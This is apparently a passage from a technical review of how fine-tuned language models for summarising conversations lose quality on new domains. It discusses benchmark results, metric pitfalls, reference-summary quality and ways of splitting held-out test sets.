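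The drops vary widely around these averages. BART's score fell by only 1.3 points when it moved from news to medical papers, but by 6.3 when it moved from CNN to the *New York Daily News*. The benchmark also uses only one training source at each level, so one that started from chats or crime reports might produce different figures.

Llama lost 2.9, 2.6 and 2.3 points, almost the same at each level. Yuan and Zhang take its steadier scores as a sign of better generalisation, but its tuning seems to have gone badly. The version tuned on SAMSum scored 17.67 on SAMSum, while the base model with a plain prompt scored 26.11. This may be because the researchers made 20 passes over the training data, against four for BART, at ten times BART's learning rate. When a model scores this low on the dataset it was tuned on, a small drop on other data is weak evidence of robustness.

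The base model is a more useful comparison. When the type of data changed, the fine-tuned Llama scored lower than its own base model in eight of the twelve tests, including all four changes of topic. Changes of topic produced the smallest generalisation gap, but an organisation choosing between these two models for a new topic would have done better to prompt the base model.

### When scores move in opposite directions

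In *Can one size fit all?*, DeLucia and Dredze (2025) used seven scores on the task of summarising several documents together. Their news data are groups of articles, and their science data are the abstracts of related papers. Their conversations are threads of Reddit comments, which are very different from telephone calls, and they had only 201 threads for training.

Three of the four systems are models of about BART's size, which the researchers fine-tuned separately on each kind of text. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, was not fine-tuned and instead received a prompt with one example from the source domain. For each system, the researchers calculated the percentage change between its score on the source domain and its score on other domains.

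When the conversation systems moved to news and science, fluency fell by 1% on average and MoverScore by 31%, while a consistency score rose by 18%. MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares a summary with a reference summary, but it lets one word partly match several others. The consistency score comes from UniEval, a model trained to grade summaries, and estimates whether the source supports the summary. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the summaries were about as fluent as before and more faithful to the source, but less like the references.

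Part of this pattern arises because the average MoverScore on the original type of data was only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so small changes produce large percentages. One system went from 0.06 to −0.04, a loss of 167%. Another, trained on science, fell from −0.02 to −0.16 on conversations, but this counts as a gain of 556% because the starting value was negative. The 31% figure also includes the prompted Llama, whose MoverScore roughly doubled. The three tuned systems alone lost about 76%.

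The 18% figure compares a system's summaries of Reddit threads with its summaries of news and science, so it mixes the effect of changing the type of data with the effect of using a different test. PRIMERA, one of the tuned systems, has identical scores on the science test whichever domain it was trained on, which suggests a mistake. Without its result for the move from conversation to science, the average gain falls to 14%.

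Comparing systems on the same test is fairer, so the next table gives this comparison for news and conversation, with scores averaged across the three tuned systems. Relevance is another UniEval score, based on comparing the whole summary with the reference.

| Tested on | Trained on | Consistency | Relevance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| News | Conversation | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
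| Conversation | Conversation | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Conversation | News | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The conversation systems still have higher consistency than the news systems on news, so the change of test does not fully explain the gain. But their relevance is much lower. A likely explanation is that they write short summaries, since the Reddit references average 58 tokens and the news references 217. A short summary has fewer chances to be wrong but is more likely to leave out the main point. On conversations, the news systems have higher relevance and lower consistency than the conversation systems.

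A mixed result like this can therefore mean that the summaries became more faithful but less complete, which averaging the percentages into one figure would hide. The rise in consistency can't show that moving a model to a new type of data makes it more truthful overall, because the score doesn't penalise omissions.

The evaluator may also be unreliable on text unlike its training data, which were altered news summaries. It scored the human-written science summaries 0.55 for consistency and the systems' summaries 0.78.

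### From one conversation dataset to another

A support centre would learn most from results for models trained on one conversation dataset and tested on another. *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (Chen, Dodda and Yang, 2022) reports such results for BART-large trained on SAMSum and tested on DialogSum, and vice versa.

| Tested on | Trained on | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
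|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | SAMSum | 53.12 | 27.95 | 49.15 |
| SAMSum | DialogSum | 31.74 | 5.93 | 29.79 |
| DialogSum | DialogSum | 47.28 | 21.18 | 44.83 |
| DialogSum | SAMSum | 33.0 | 13.5 | 27.0 |

BART's ROUGE-1 score on SAMSum was 21 points, or 40%, lower when it was trained on the other dataset. This figure is doubtful because BART's reported score of 31.74 is identical to the one the 2021 DialogSum paper gave for its small Transformer on the same test. The 2022 table may contain the weaker model's score by mistake, in which case it overstates BART's drop.

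The last row is better evidence. The researchers took a ready-made BART model tuned on SAMSum and ran it on DialogSum, where its ROUGE-1 score fell by 14 points, or 30%. Three other models, tuned on SAMSum and sometimes also on news, scored between 26.6 and 33.8. If the three ROUGE scores are combined as Yuan and Zhang do, the BART model's score fell from about 35.5 to 22.9, or 35%.

This loss is as large as the average loss from a change of genre in the benchmark, even though DialogSum and SAMSum both consist of short everyday dialogues in English. One visible difference is the length of the reference summaries, which average 18% of the dialogue's length in DialogSum and 30% in SAMSum. Some of the loss may therefore come from differences in summary style rather than content. ROUGE is also a poor guide to which summaries people prefer. In the same study, the summary with the higher ROUGE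 score was the one people preferred in only 55.3% of cases, little better than chance.

The study was mainly about training summarisers on human feedback. Two annotators highlighted the important passages in 1,000 DialogSum dialogues and compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers then trained BART further on these judgements. On DialogSum, people preferred the new model's summaries to ordinary BART's in 82% of cases. On SAMSum, which it had not been trained on, the new model scored 33.58 in ROUGE-1, against the doubtful 31.74 for ordinary BART. Feedback on DialogSum therefore recovered at most a small part of the loss on SAMSum.

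Even a change of topic within one dataset can be visible to readers. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-Oriented Prefix-Tuning*, trained BART on four of the five kinds of booking in TODSum and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each kind. Evaluators rated 50 summaries from each unseen kind on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | Fluency | Factual consistency | Relevance to the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
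| Reference summaries | 4.95 | 4.28 | 4.71 |
| BART on an unseen kind of booking | 4.19 | 3.55 | 3.19 |

BART's summaries fell furthest behind the references on relevance to the domain. The researchers describe a summary of a restaurant booking that included "book a restaurant room", a phrase suited to hotels. They give no ratings for BART on the kinds of booking it was trained on, so part of the gap may have been present on those bookings too. Scores rose steadily as they added dialogues of the new kind to the training data, and improved markedly between 50 and 100 examples.

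These conversation results all come from BART, which is much weaker than the models an organisation would tune today, so those models may not lose the same amount of quality.

### Adapters from another field

An adapter is the small set of weights that LoRA or a similar method adds to a model. An organisation without summaries of its own could, in principle, borrow an adapter trained on someone else's data. Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025), in *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using text from science, medicine, law and news but no conversations. They trained six types of adapter on each of 14 datasets, with up to 1,000 examples each, and tested the best ones on 100 new documents from each field.

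The table gives the best ROUGE result in each group. It lists the combined ROUGE score first, then FActScore, which measures faithfulness fact by fact. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

| Tested on | Base model | Adapter from the same field | Adapters from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 22.7 / 97.4 | 27.5 / 94.9 | 19.7 / 97.5 |
| Medicine | 25.8 / 95.9 | 28.6 / 94.2 | 24.2 / 91.9 |
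| Law | 23.6 / 92.6 | 24.1 / 91.7 | 21.5 / 88.9 |
| News | 24.9 / 97.7 | 29.8 / 89.1 | 24.4 / 95.6 |

In every case, adapters trained on the same field as the test data raised ROUGE but lowered FActScore, with a drop of almost nine points on news. Adapters trained on other fields had lower ROUGE than the base model in all four fields and lower FActScore in three. Afzal and colleagues still recommend them as a practical fallback when no adapter from the right field exists.

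The paper's human evaluation suggests the opposite. Annotators from each field compared summaries of 25 documents and preferred the borrowed adapters' summaries to the base model's in only 2% of cases in science, 18% in medicine, 16% in news and 10% in law. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few documents, but the share was low in all four fields.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new field, because each borrowed result comes from two or three merged adapters, and merging lowered scores by itself. Two merged science adapters scored 17.0 on science, below either one alone and even below the borrowed combination. A single adapter from a neighbouring field might lose less.

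### Whether word overlap predicts the gain

Li, Miao and colleagues (2024) claim in *Word Matters* that a team can predict the effect of tuning from the texts alone, which would save a lot of work. They define the gain as the tuned model's ROUGE minus the base model's on the target data, and the overlap as how often the words of the target data occur in the training data. Each target dataset also has a difficulty λ, which is its compression divided by the ROUGE score between its documents and their summaries. They claim that overlap has an approximately linear relation to λ × gain.

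They tested it with small models on news, medical papers, SAMSum and WikiHow, training on one and testing on the others. Across the twelve resulting pairs for Llama-2 7B, the correlation between overlap and λ × gain is about 0.80, calculated from the published figures. But λ is six times as large for WikiHow as for SAMSum, so multiplying by it weights some gains much more heavily than others. The correlation between overlap and the plain gain in ROUGE, which is what a buyer would care about, is about 0.45. The largest gain, 3.28 points from news to medical papers, came with an overlap of only 2.9%, while the highest overlap was 8.9%.

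The models also performed very badly. Llama-2 scored 5.22 on SAMSum before tuning, and between 2.99 and 6.36 after tuning on another dataset. The researchers checked their predictions using only Bloom-1.1B, a still smaller model, on new samples from the same four datasets, so the check did not involve an unfamiliar kind of text.

The adapter study provides an independent test, because Afzal and colleagues measured how much vocabulary each training dataset shared with the test documents. They report a strong link between similarity and performance, but their table doesn't support this for vocabulary. The dataset with the highest overlap didn't produce the best adapter in any of the four fields. The best science adapter was trained on SciTLDR, a set of very short summaries of papers, which shared 17% of its vocabulary with the test documents, compared with 42% for the arXiv dataset. The study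 also used a measure that compares meaning in context. The best adapters for science and law came from the datasets closest to the test documents by that measure, but the best adapters for medicine and news did not.

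## What a model learns in fine-tuning that does not carry over

During fine-tuning, a model lowers its loss by learning anything that helps it predict the next word of a reference summary. Suppose that every reference in a company's archive has two sentences, takes the customer's problem from the first minute of the call and names one of the same ten agents. The model can learn these regularities along with the skill of summarising. They also raise its score on an in-distribution test, because the test references share them. On conversations from elsewhere, they can lead the model to write summaries that are too short, leave out what was said late in the conversation or name the wrong person.

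Very few studies have isolated one of these habits in a conversation summariser. Much of the evidence comes instead from work on news and question answering, and from comparisons between datasets.

### Length and format

Reference summaries differ enormously in length. In the 14 datasets that Afzal and colleagues used to train adapters, the average summary ranged from 23 tokens to more than 1,000. Conversation datasets also vary widely, as the samples in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark show:

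| Dataset | Conversation (tokens) | Reference (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench (doctor–patient consultations) | 1,416 | 546 | 2.6 |
| TweetSumm (customer support) | 279 | 48 | 5.8 |
| SAMSum (chats) | 212 | 36 | 5.9 |
| MediaSum (CNN interviews) | 2,501 | 45 | 56 |
| MeetingBank (city council meetings) | 9,906 | 106 | 93 |

CNN prefers two-sentence descriptions of its interviews, and a training set of only those interviews has no examples that separate this preference from the task of summarising. A model fine-tuned on that set will probably write two sentences about a medical consultation, where a doctor would expect a page.

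Models learn format readily, perhaps because it recurs in every training example. *sui-1* (2026) compares a model trained specifically to summarise long documents with four general models of 24 to 70 billion weights. The trained model scored 0.895 for keeping to the required language, plan and paragraph structure, while the general models scored between 0.137 and 0.411. The researchers call this gap their key finding. The gain is useful to anyone who wants exactly that format, but it came on the format the model was trained to produce.

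A summarisation model can keep the format of its training summaries even when the new text calls for a different one. DeLucia and Dredze ran two systems, both about the size of BART, on the same Reddit thread. The one trained on news picked out quotations, and the one trained on science inserted citations, though the reference summary did neither. A prompted Llama 3.1 8B changed its style much less. The researchers concluded that differences in summary style affected transfer more than differences in subject. A model tuned on support calls might therefore do better on sales calls with the same note format than on support calls from a department with a different one.

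A tuned model can also copy stock phrasing from its training summaries. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on news summaries written by a stronger "teacher" model. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed one pattern: they opened with "The article discusses", then described what "the author" argued or advised, and ended with what the article recommended. The pattern appeared in summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and goal-line technology. It also appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries, compared with about 0.2% of human references and of summaries from models trained only on Reddit posts.

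These were news articles, so the pattern at least suited the kind of text. With conversations, the worry is that a phrase such as "The customer contacted the agent about" would appear in a summary of a board meeting. A model used as a judge may not catch this. Karouzos and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-5-nano, did not penalise the repeated pattern, because each summary was fluent and well organised on its own.

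### Where the important facts come

In TweetSumm, the summary sentence about the customer mostly draws on the customer's first message, so a model tuned on that dataset can do well by focusing mostly on the opening. In other conversations, the main points come elsewhere. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) observe in *DIONYSUS* that daily chats scatter the facts over many turns, while meetings and consultations often contain a turn in which someone sums up. For instance, a doctor may explain the outcome at the end.

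One experiment shows how a learned way of selecting content can suit one kind of conversation and not another. Researchers trained two versions of a model on a large collection of unlabelled dialogues. One version learned to reproduce a few important turns from each dialogue, and the other learned to reproduce a summary that a helper model had written. On SAMSum, which neither version had trained on, the first scored 23.5 in ROUGE-1 and the second 41.3. On TweetSumm they scored 22.1 and 29.4. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers had trained the helper partly on DialogSum, whose everyday dialogues resemble SAMSum's. The models are also old and weak.

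An engineering decision can build in the same assumption. PRIMERA, one of the systems that DeLucia and Dredze tested, cuts off the ends of documents that are too long for it. They point out that news is the only kind of text for which researchers have shown that the beginning matters more. The product meetings in Zhou's sample average 8,897 tokens, so a summariser that read only the first 4,096 would miss more than half of a typical meeting, including any decisions made at the end. Researchers can measure a model's bias towards the opening directly by moving the important turns to different places in a transcript.

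### Names from the training set

The clearest example of training content leaking into new summaries comes from a study of French political debates, *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness* (Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues, 2026). The study tested four models small enough to run locally, because the summaries were for a company whose privacy rules forbid sending transcripts to outside services. The company's speech recogniser produces text without capitals or punctuation, and the transcripts don't mark who is speaking.

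The researchers had very little company data, so they used FREDSum, a public collection of French debates with human-written summaries, and degraded its careful transcripts to resemble their own. They removed the speaker labels and formatting and joined the turns together. They also replaced some words with an "unknown" marker or a similar-sounding word, inserted interjections such as "euh", and shuffled stretches of text together to imitate a fault in the company's system.

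Each model summarised the damaged debates in four ways: with a simple prompt, with a prompt that set out steps, after LoRA fine-tuning on the clean transcripts, and after LoRA fine-tuning on the damaged ones. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores and includes the simple prompt on clean transcripts for comparison.

| Model | Simple prompt, clean transcripts | Simple prompt | Prompt with steps | Tuned on clean | Tuned on damaged |
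|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.2 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.4 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.0 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Flan-T5-large | 15.1 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning helped only the DeepSeek model. The other three did worse after tuning than with the simple prompt, and Abrougui and colleagues report that these models overfitted and copied fragments of the damaged input. The tuned DeepSeek model's summaries were also rated the most readable, averaging 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for Mistral and 2.5 for DeepSeek with the simple prompt.

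The researchers then compared the tuned DeepSeek model with Mistral, which they prompted with steps. The DeepSeek summaries named 62.9% of the people they should have named, and Mistral's named 8.2%. Hallucinated names came to 5.6% for DeepSeek and 73.1% for Mistral. DeepSeek identified every speaker in 48.3% of the debates and Mistral in 17.2%. The comparison changes the model as well as the method, and the researchers reported no name scores for DeepSeek without tuning, so it is unknown how much of the lead came from tuning.

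The lead disappeared on the company's own data, five debates with manual summaries. DeepSeek scored 14 in ROUGE-L and 60.7 in BERTScore, and Mistral scored 13 and 59.5. The two models identified speakers about equally well. Mistral conveyed the themes of the discussion more clearly, though one of its summaries was unreadable. DeepSeek sometimes invented exchanges between speakers or attributed quotations to people from its training debates.

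Five debates are too few to rank the systems, but the misattributed quotations are informative even in a small sample because the names can only have come from the model's training. They also suggest a possible reason for the good result on FREDSum. Without speaker labels, a summariser has to work out who is talking from the few names mentioned in the discussion. If the same politicians appear in the training and test debates, a tuned model can supply the missing names from memory and will often be right. The paper doesn't report how many names the two sets share, so this is a guess.

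The paper is also inconsistent about which DeepSeek model was used in these later tests. Its results table defines FN as fine-tuning on the noisy transcripts, but the text describes "DeepSeek-8B (FN)" as fine-tuned on the clean ones. The clean version seems more likely, because it scored better and the researchers say they chose the most readable systems. If so, the noise in the company data was unfamiliar to the model, as were the speakers and topics, and could help explain the failure. Noise would be a less convincing explanation if the model had been tuned on the noisy debate transcripts.

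Earlier work on question answering suggests how such borrowing might arise. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way it learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples (described in Dang, Hu and colleagues, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2025). A summariser that can't tell who is speaking may likewise produce the sort of name that its reference summaries contained. If the broadband company tuned a model on calls handled by ten agents and then used it on a contractor's calls, the name of one of those ten might appear in the notes.

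### What the references leave out

Fine-tuning treats the reference as the right answer, so the quality of the references limits what the model can learn. Zhou and colleagues measured that quality with the same procedure they used to grade 28 models. For each of 1,800 conversations, Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts and then reviewed its own list. The researchers accepted the facts Gemini kept and judged the rejected ones themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 then checked which key facts each summary contained.

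The human-written references contained 39.1% of the key facts on average, compared with 42.6% for summaries by GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model in the study. The table compares the references' completeness with that of two small models, one of them with and without a reasoning phase.

| Conversations | Human references | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with reasoning | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 15.1 | 34.7 | 42.3 | 67.9 |
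| Media interviews | 17.7 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Customer service | 32.3 | 70.0 | 76.9 | 91.5 |
| Daily life | 38.7 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 81.4 |
| Screenplays | 49.1 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Healthcare | 81.8 | 61.6 | 67.5 | 85.8 |
| All | 39.1 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 73.7 |

Meetings have 19.5 key facts on average, so a typical reference contains about three of them. Fewer than half of the sentences in the meeting references contain a key fact.

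Tuning Qwen3-8B on references like these will probably teach it to leave things out. Zhou and colleagues did not tune any models, so this is an inference, but it follows closely from how the loss works. Without tuning, the prompted model mentions about a third of a meeting's key facts, and each reference that stops after three facts makes the model more likely to stop early. By the same reasoning, tuning could teach the model to include more in consultation summaries, because the references there are more complete than its own summaries. An organisation can check which case applies by grading a sample of its references and of the base model's summaries against the same list of key facts.

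The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model proposed the key facts, and its choices may be closer to those of other language models than to a minute-taker's. MediaSum's references are broadcasters' descriptions and topic lines, not written as full accounts of the interviews. The researchers also validated their automatic fact-checker on summaries by models, not on human references. These problems could explain a few percentage points, but hardly the gap in support conversations, where the reference contains 32.3% of the key facts and GPT-5-mini's summary contains 91.5%.

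Small models can do much worse on some kinds of conversation even without tuning. With only a prompt, Qwen3-8B's completeness halves from 70.0 in customer service to 34.7 in meetings. If a company tuned it on support chats and then used it on meetings, much of the drop would have occurred anyway. GLM-4-9B, another small model without reasoning, captured only 19.2% of the key facts in meetings. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's overall completeness by about six points but lowered its faithfulness slightly, from 92.9 to 92.6. With reasoning, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 gained almost five points of completeness and lost 0.4 of faithfulness.

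Training on better reference summaries can also improve a model outside its training domain. Karouzos and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on human summaries of Reddit posts, and a judge model rated its summaries of news articles above the human references in 36.1% of cases. When they replaced the Reddit references with summaries by a stronger teacher model, that share rose to 44.2%. On Reddit posts it rose from 59.6% to 72.4%, so the gap between the two domains widened from 23.5 to 28.2 percentage points.

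### What the references add

References also contain statements that the conversation doesn't support. In Zhou's benchmark, human references averaged 81.6% for faithfulness, with a low of 76.9% for media interviews. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) split SAMSum's human summaries into single claims and checked them with a small hallucination detector, which accepted 75.5%. The two studies differ on how people compare with models. Mei's detector accepted only 61.4% of GPT-5's claims about the same chats, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 93.1% for daily-life conversations and the human references 84.9%. The choice of checker clearly affects these figures, but both checkers rejected a substantial share of the human claims.

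Unsupported details in reference summaries affect training because the loss is calculated the same way whether or not the transcript supports a word. If a reference summary includes the fact that the customer lives in Leeds, but nobody mentions it on the call, the model can't lower its loss on "Leeds" by reading the transcript more carefully. It can only memorise the detail or become more likely to guess. Over thousands of examples, this would teach the model to add plausible details from outside the conversation.

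Research on question answering offers some support. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that models became more likely to hallucinate as the share of fine-tuning facts they didn't already know increased. These models answered from memory rather than from a document. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that hallucinations appear as soon as a model begins to learn new facts about people, and that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages what it had learned about others. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented the damage.

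Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that learning new facts during fine-tuning, rather than fine-tuning itself, made a model less accurate on facts it had previously got right. They sorted short factual questions from Wikipedia into those that a model always answered correctly and those that it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions of each sort and tracked its accuracy on other questions that it had answered correctly before training. Accuracy on these first rose to 93%, as the model learned the question format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. A model fine-tuned only on familiar facts stayed at about 96%.

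How much the model forgot also depended on the names in the new facts. The researchers invented entities, giving some realistic names and others random identifiers. After learning that the fictional "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. If this holds for company data, product names that look like ordinary place names would cause more forgetting than serial numbers.

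LoRA did not solve the problem. It left accuracy on the known facts between 78% and 84%, close to the 78% after full fine-tuning. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information across positions in the text, kept accuracy at 93% but blocked nearly all new facts. That could be useful for an organisation that wants to teach a note format and nothing else. A second remedy, self-distillation, adds a term to the loss:

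$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

*L*_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. θ₁ is a copy of the model frozen after one pass over the familiar facts, when it had learned the format but no new facts. *L*_distill grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With self-distillation, accuracy fell by only about two points from its peak, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it.

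The effect may be smaller in summarisation, because a summariser works from a transcript and depends less on its memory than a model answering quiz questions, but none of these studies measured it there. In a test closer to ordinary use, Kaplan's team tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions with new facts mixed in. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below its level before tuning.

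### Why equal test scores can hide different models

Even a careful in-distribution test can't detect most of these habits. Researchers call the underlying problem underspecification: the training data and the validation score do not determine which of many possible models training will produce. Let *R*_in(θ) be a model's average error on in-distribution data. The models that a validation test can't tell apart, within a small margin ε, are

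$$\Theta_\varepsilon=\{\theta : R_{\text{in}}(\theta)\le \min_{\theta'} R_{\text{in}}(\theta')+\varepsilon\}$$

Training produces one of a set of models that fit the training data similarly well, but these models may have very different errors on unseen data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that this happens because the training objective estimates error only on in-domain data, so it does not determine performance on other data.

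Suppose that in every training call, the agent promises to ring back. One model learns to check who made the promise, and another learns to write "The agent will ring back" whenever anyone mentions a return call. The two models write identical summaries of held-out calls from the same archive. On sales calls, customers often say that they will ring back, and the second model wrongly attributes each of those promises to the agent.

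*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrated the effect with BERT, an early language model. The researchers pre-trained five copies that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, and then fine-tuned each copy 20 times with further seeds. In stress tests, the resulting models differed widely in how much they relied on shortcuts based on stereotypes. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises the same concern about medical imaging and argues that, because results vary between seeds, calling one model better than another should require stronger evidence.

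None of these three studies involved summaries, but Karouzos and colleagues found something similar. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit posts with several methods and tested it on Reddit posts and news. The scores are win rates, the percentage of cases in which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to the human reference.

| Training on Reddit posts | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
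| Imitation of reference summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| Imitation, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

ORPO and DPO train on a fixed set of pairs in which people preferred one summary to the other. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning: the model writes several summaries, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The ORPO and GRPO models score less than two points apart on Reddit posts, but more than 23 points apart on news. They differed in training method as well as seed, so chance alone did not cause the gap on news. But a buyer who tested them only on Reddit posts, the in-distribution data, would consider them about equal.

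### When fine-tuning helps elsewhere

The best case for fine-tuning, in the same table, is that training Llama to imitate summaries of Reddit posts more than doubled its win rate on news, from 15.96 to 36.07. The model evidently learned something about summarising in general as well as what is specific to Reddit. In Manuvinakurike's older tests, tuning on council meetings didn't harm summaries of everyday chats.

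However, Karouzos and colleagues started from models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and such models summarise poorly when only given a prompt. An organisation would normally start from an instruction-tuned model, so it has less to gain from fine-tuning. The improvement also depended on the model. When the researchers tuned OLMo-3-7B on the same Reddit summaries, its win rate on news stayed at about 39%.

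Reinforcement learning may carry over better than imitation. The GRPO model's gap is 3.79 points, compared with 23.50 after imitation alone. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that methods such as DPO repeatedly reinforce whatever distinguishes a fixed set of examples, while GRPO trains on summaries that change as the model does. GRPO penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. It also trains the model to continue from its own words, which imitation of a reference never does.

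The evidence for a general advantage is weaker than the gaps make it look. DPO has the largest gap in the table, but its win rate on news is within a point of GRPO's, so the two are about equally good for news summaries, and DPO is much better on Reddit posts. With OLMo-3-7B, GRPO had the larger gap, at 8.30 points compared with 1.00 for DPO. All of these results are for transfer from posts to news, and none involve conversations.

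Mei and colleagues used reinforcement learning on conversations, and their results depended heavily on what the reward measured. They trained a Qwen3 model on SAMSum with a reward for resembling the reference in wording, meaning and length. In the model's reasoning mode, their detector accepted 68.5% of its claims, compared with 75.5% of the claims in the references. Adding a reward for covering the key information, drawing sound inferences, staying faithful and being concise raised the model's figure to 83.5% and lowered ROUGE-1 by only one point. All the test chats came from SAMSum, so they shared the format, length and style of the training data.

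## Building held-out test sets that resemble real use

A test can expose a learned habit only if some of its conversations break the pattern that produced the habit. Shuffling all the examples and setting some aside, the usual way to build a test set, rarely yields such conversations. Suppose a broadband customer rang four times about the same fault. With a random 20% held out, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four calls is in the training set and at least one is in the test set. The two sets will also share agents, note template and months.

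### How much a random split can flatter

*Splytters* (2026), a software library for making harder splits, includes a toy demonstration in which a classifier tells apart two crescents of points. The same classifier got 98% right on a random split, but 59% to 91% on five splits that made the test points unlike the training points.

Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, used 1.26 million lines of purchase records from two US state governments, each with a category code that a program must predict from a short description. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so about 61% of the test rows in a random split had a description that also appeared in the training data. On California's orders, the best simple classifier scored 56.0% on descriptions from its training data and 31.9% on new ones.

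The random split also hid a difference between models. One program copied the code of the most similar training item, which works well when the test repeats the training data. On one of the two collections, the random split showed no clear difference between this program and a fine-tuned language model, while three stricter splits put the language model 2.3 to 3.6 points ahead. Gupta also checked the estimates against real use, in a commercial product on trial with three organisations. Reviewers accepted 32.4% of the system's suggestions for unfamiliar items, close to the 31.9% estimate for new descriptions.

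Purchase lines are much more repetitive than conversations, and the same call will seldom occur twice word for word. Conversations built on a common template are more alike. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) describes small models tuned to turn requests into plans for drug research. The original random split put different wordings of the same plan in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept all wordings of a plan in the same set, the tuned models got the whole sequence of steps right for only 45% to 55% of the test requests, though they still did far better than the untuned models.

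A random split shows whether training worked at all. It also gives a fair estimate of performance if the tool's future conversations will come from the same customers, agents and products as the existing data. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) recommends choosing a split to suit the purpose of the evaluation and says that no single choice is right.

### Five ways to split

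A team can instead hold out every conversation that shares some property. For the broadband company, the options might look like this:

| Split by | Conversations held out | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | All calls with certain agents or customers | The model relies on names or phrases it has met before |
| Site or client | All calls that the contractor took | It has learned one office's way of writing notes |
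| Topic | All calls about television packages | It relies on familiar vocabulary and typical outcomes |
| Date | All calls since October | New products, prices or policies catch it out |
| Channel | All web chats, or all calls from mobile phones | It relies on the layout or transcription errors of one kind of transcript |

To split by speaker, a team assigns each person to either training or testing. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) did this in *WAXAL* for speech recognisers in 19 African languages, so that a recogniser couldn't gain from having heard a voice before. They had first split 13 of the languages by utterance and had to redo them. A summariser works from text, but it can still memorise names, as happened with the five company debates, when a tuned model attributed quotations to people from its training set.

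Splitting support calls by speaker leaves less usable data, because each call has two speakers. Suppose that the company holds out three of its ten agents and a fifth of its customers, and that calls are spread evenly. Only 6% of calls then have both a held-out agent and a held-out customer, and 56% have neither. The remaining 38% have one held-out speaker, so they can't go into either set. The test set also shrank in *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of detecting frustration in speech, from 150 acted turns when split by dialogue to 42 when split by speaker.

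Splitting the data by site often reveals differences in house style. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026), a model that writes reports from brain recordings scored 0.557 in ROUGE-1 when trained and tested at the same hospital site, and 0.359 on the same test when trained at another site. BERTScore fell only from 0.870 to 0.802, and the researchers conclude that the model kept much of the content but not the local reporting conventions. That may be right, but BERTScore also fell little in Demeter's experiments, where readers found the summaries much less useful.

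Zhao's team split their data by topic, training on four kinds of booking and testing on the fifth. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) reports a similar test on a preparatory step, sorting passages of hospital notes into categories. A tuned Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.94 on the kind of notes it had trained on and 0.60 on notes from newborn intensive care. The untuned model scored only four points lower on the newborn notes, and that test had just 227 passages.

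A split by date comes closest to what happens after release, because the model is trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Gupta held out whole periods in this way. He measured how many items appeared on both sides of the split but left them in, because organisations do reorder the same items. Likewise, when the broadband company splits its data by date, it should keep customers who ring again about an old fault, because such customers will also ring after release. It should remove them from a test of how the tool handles new customers.

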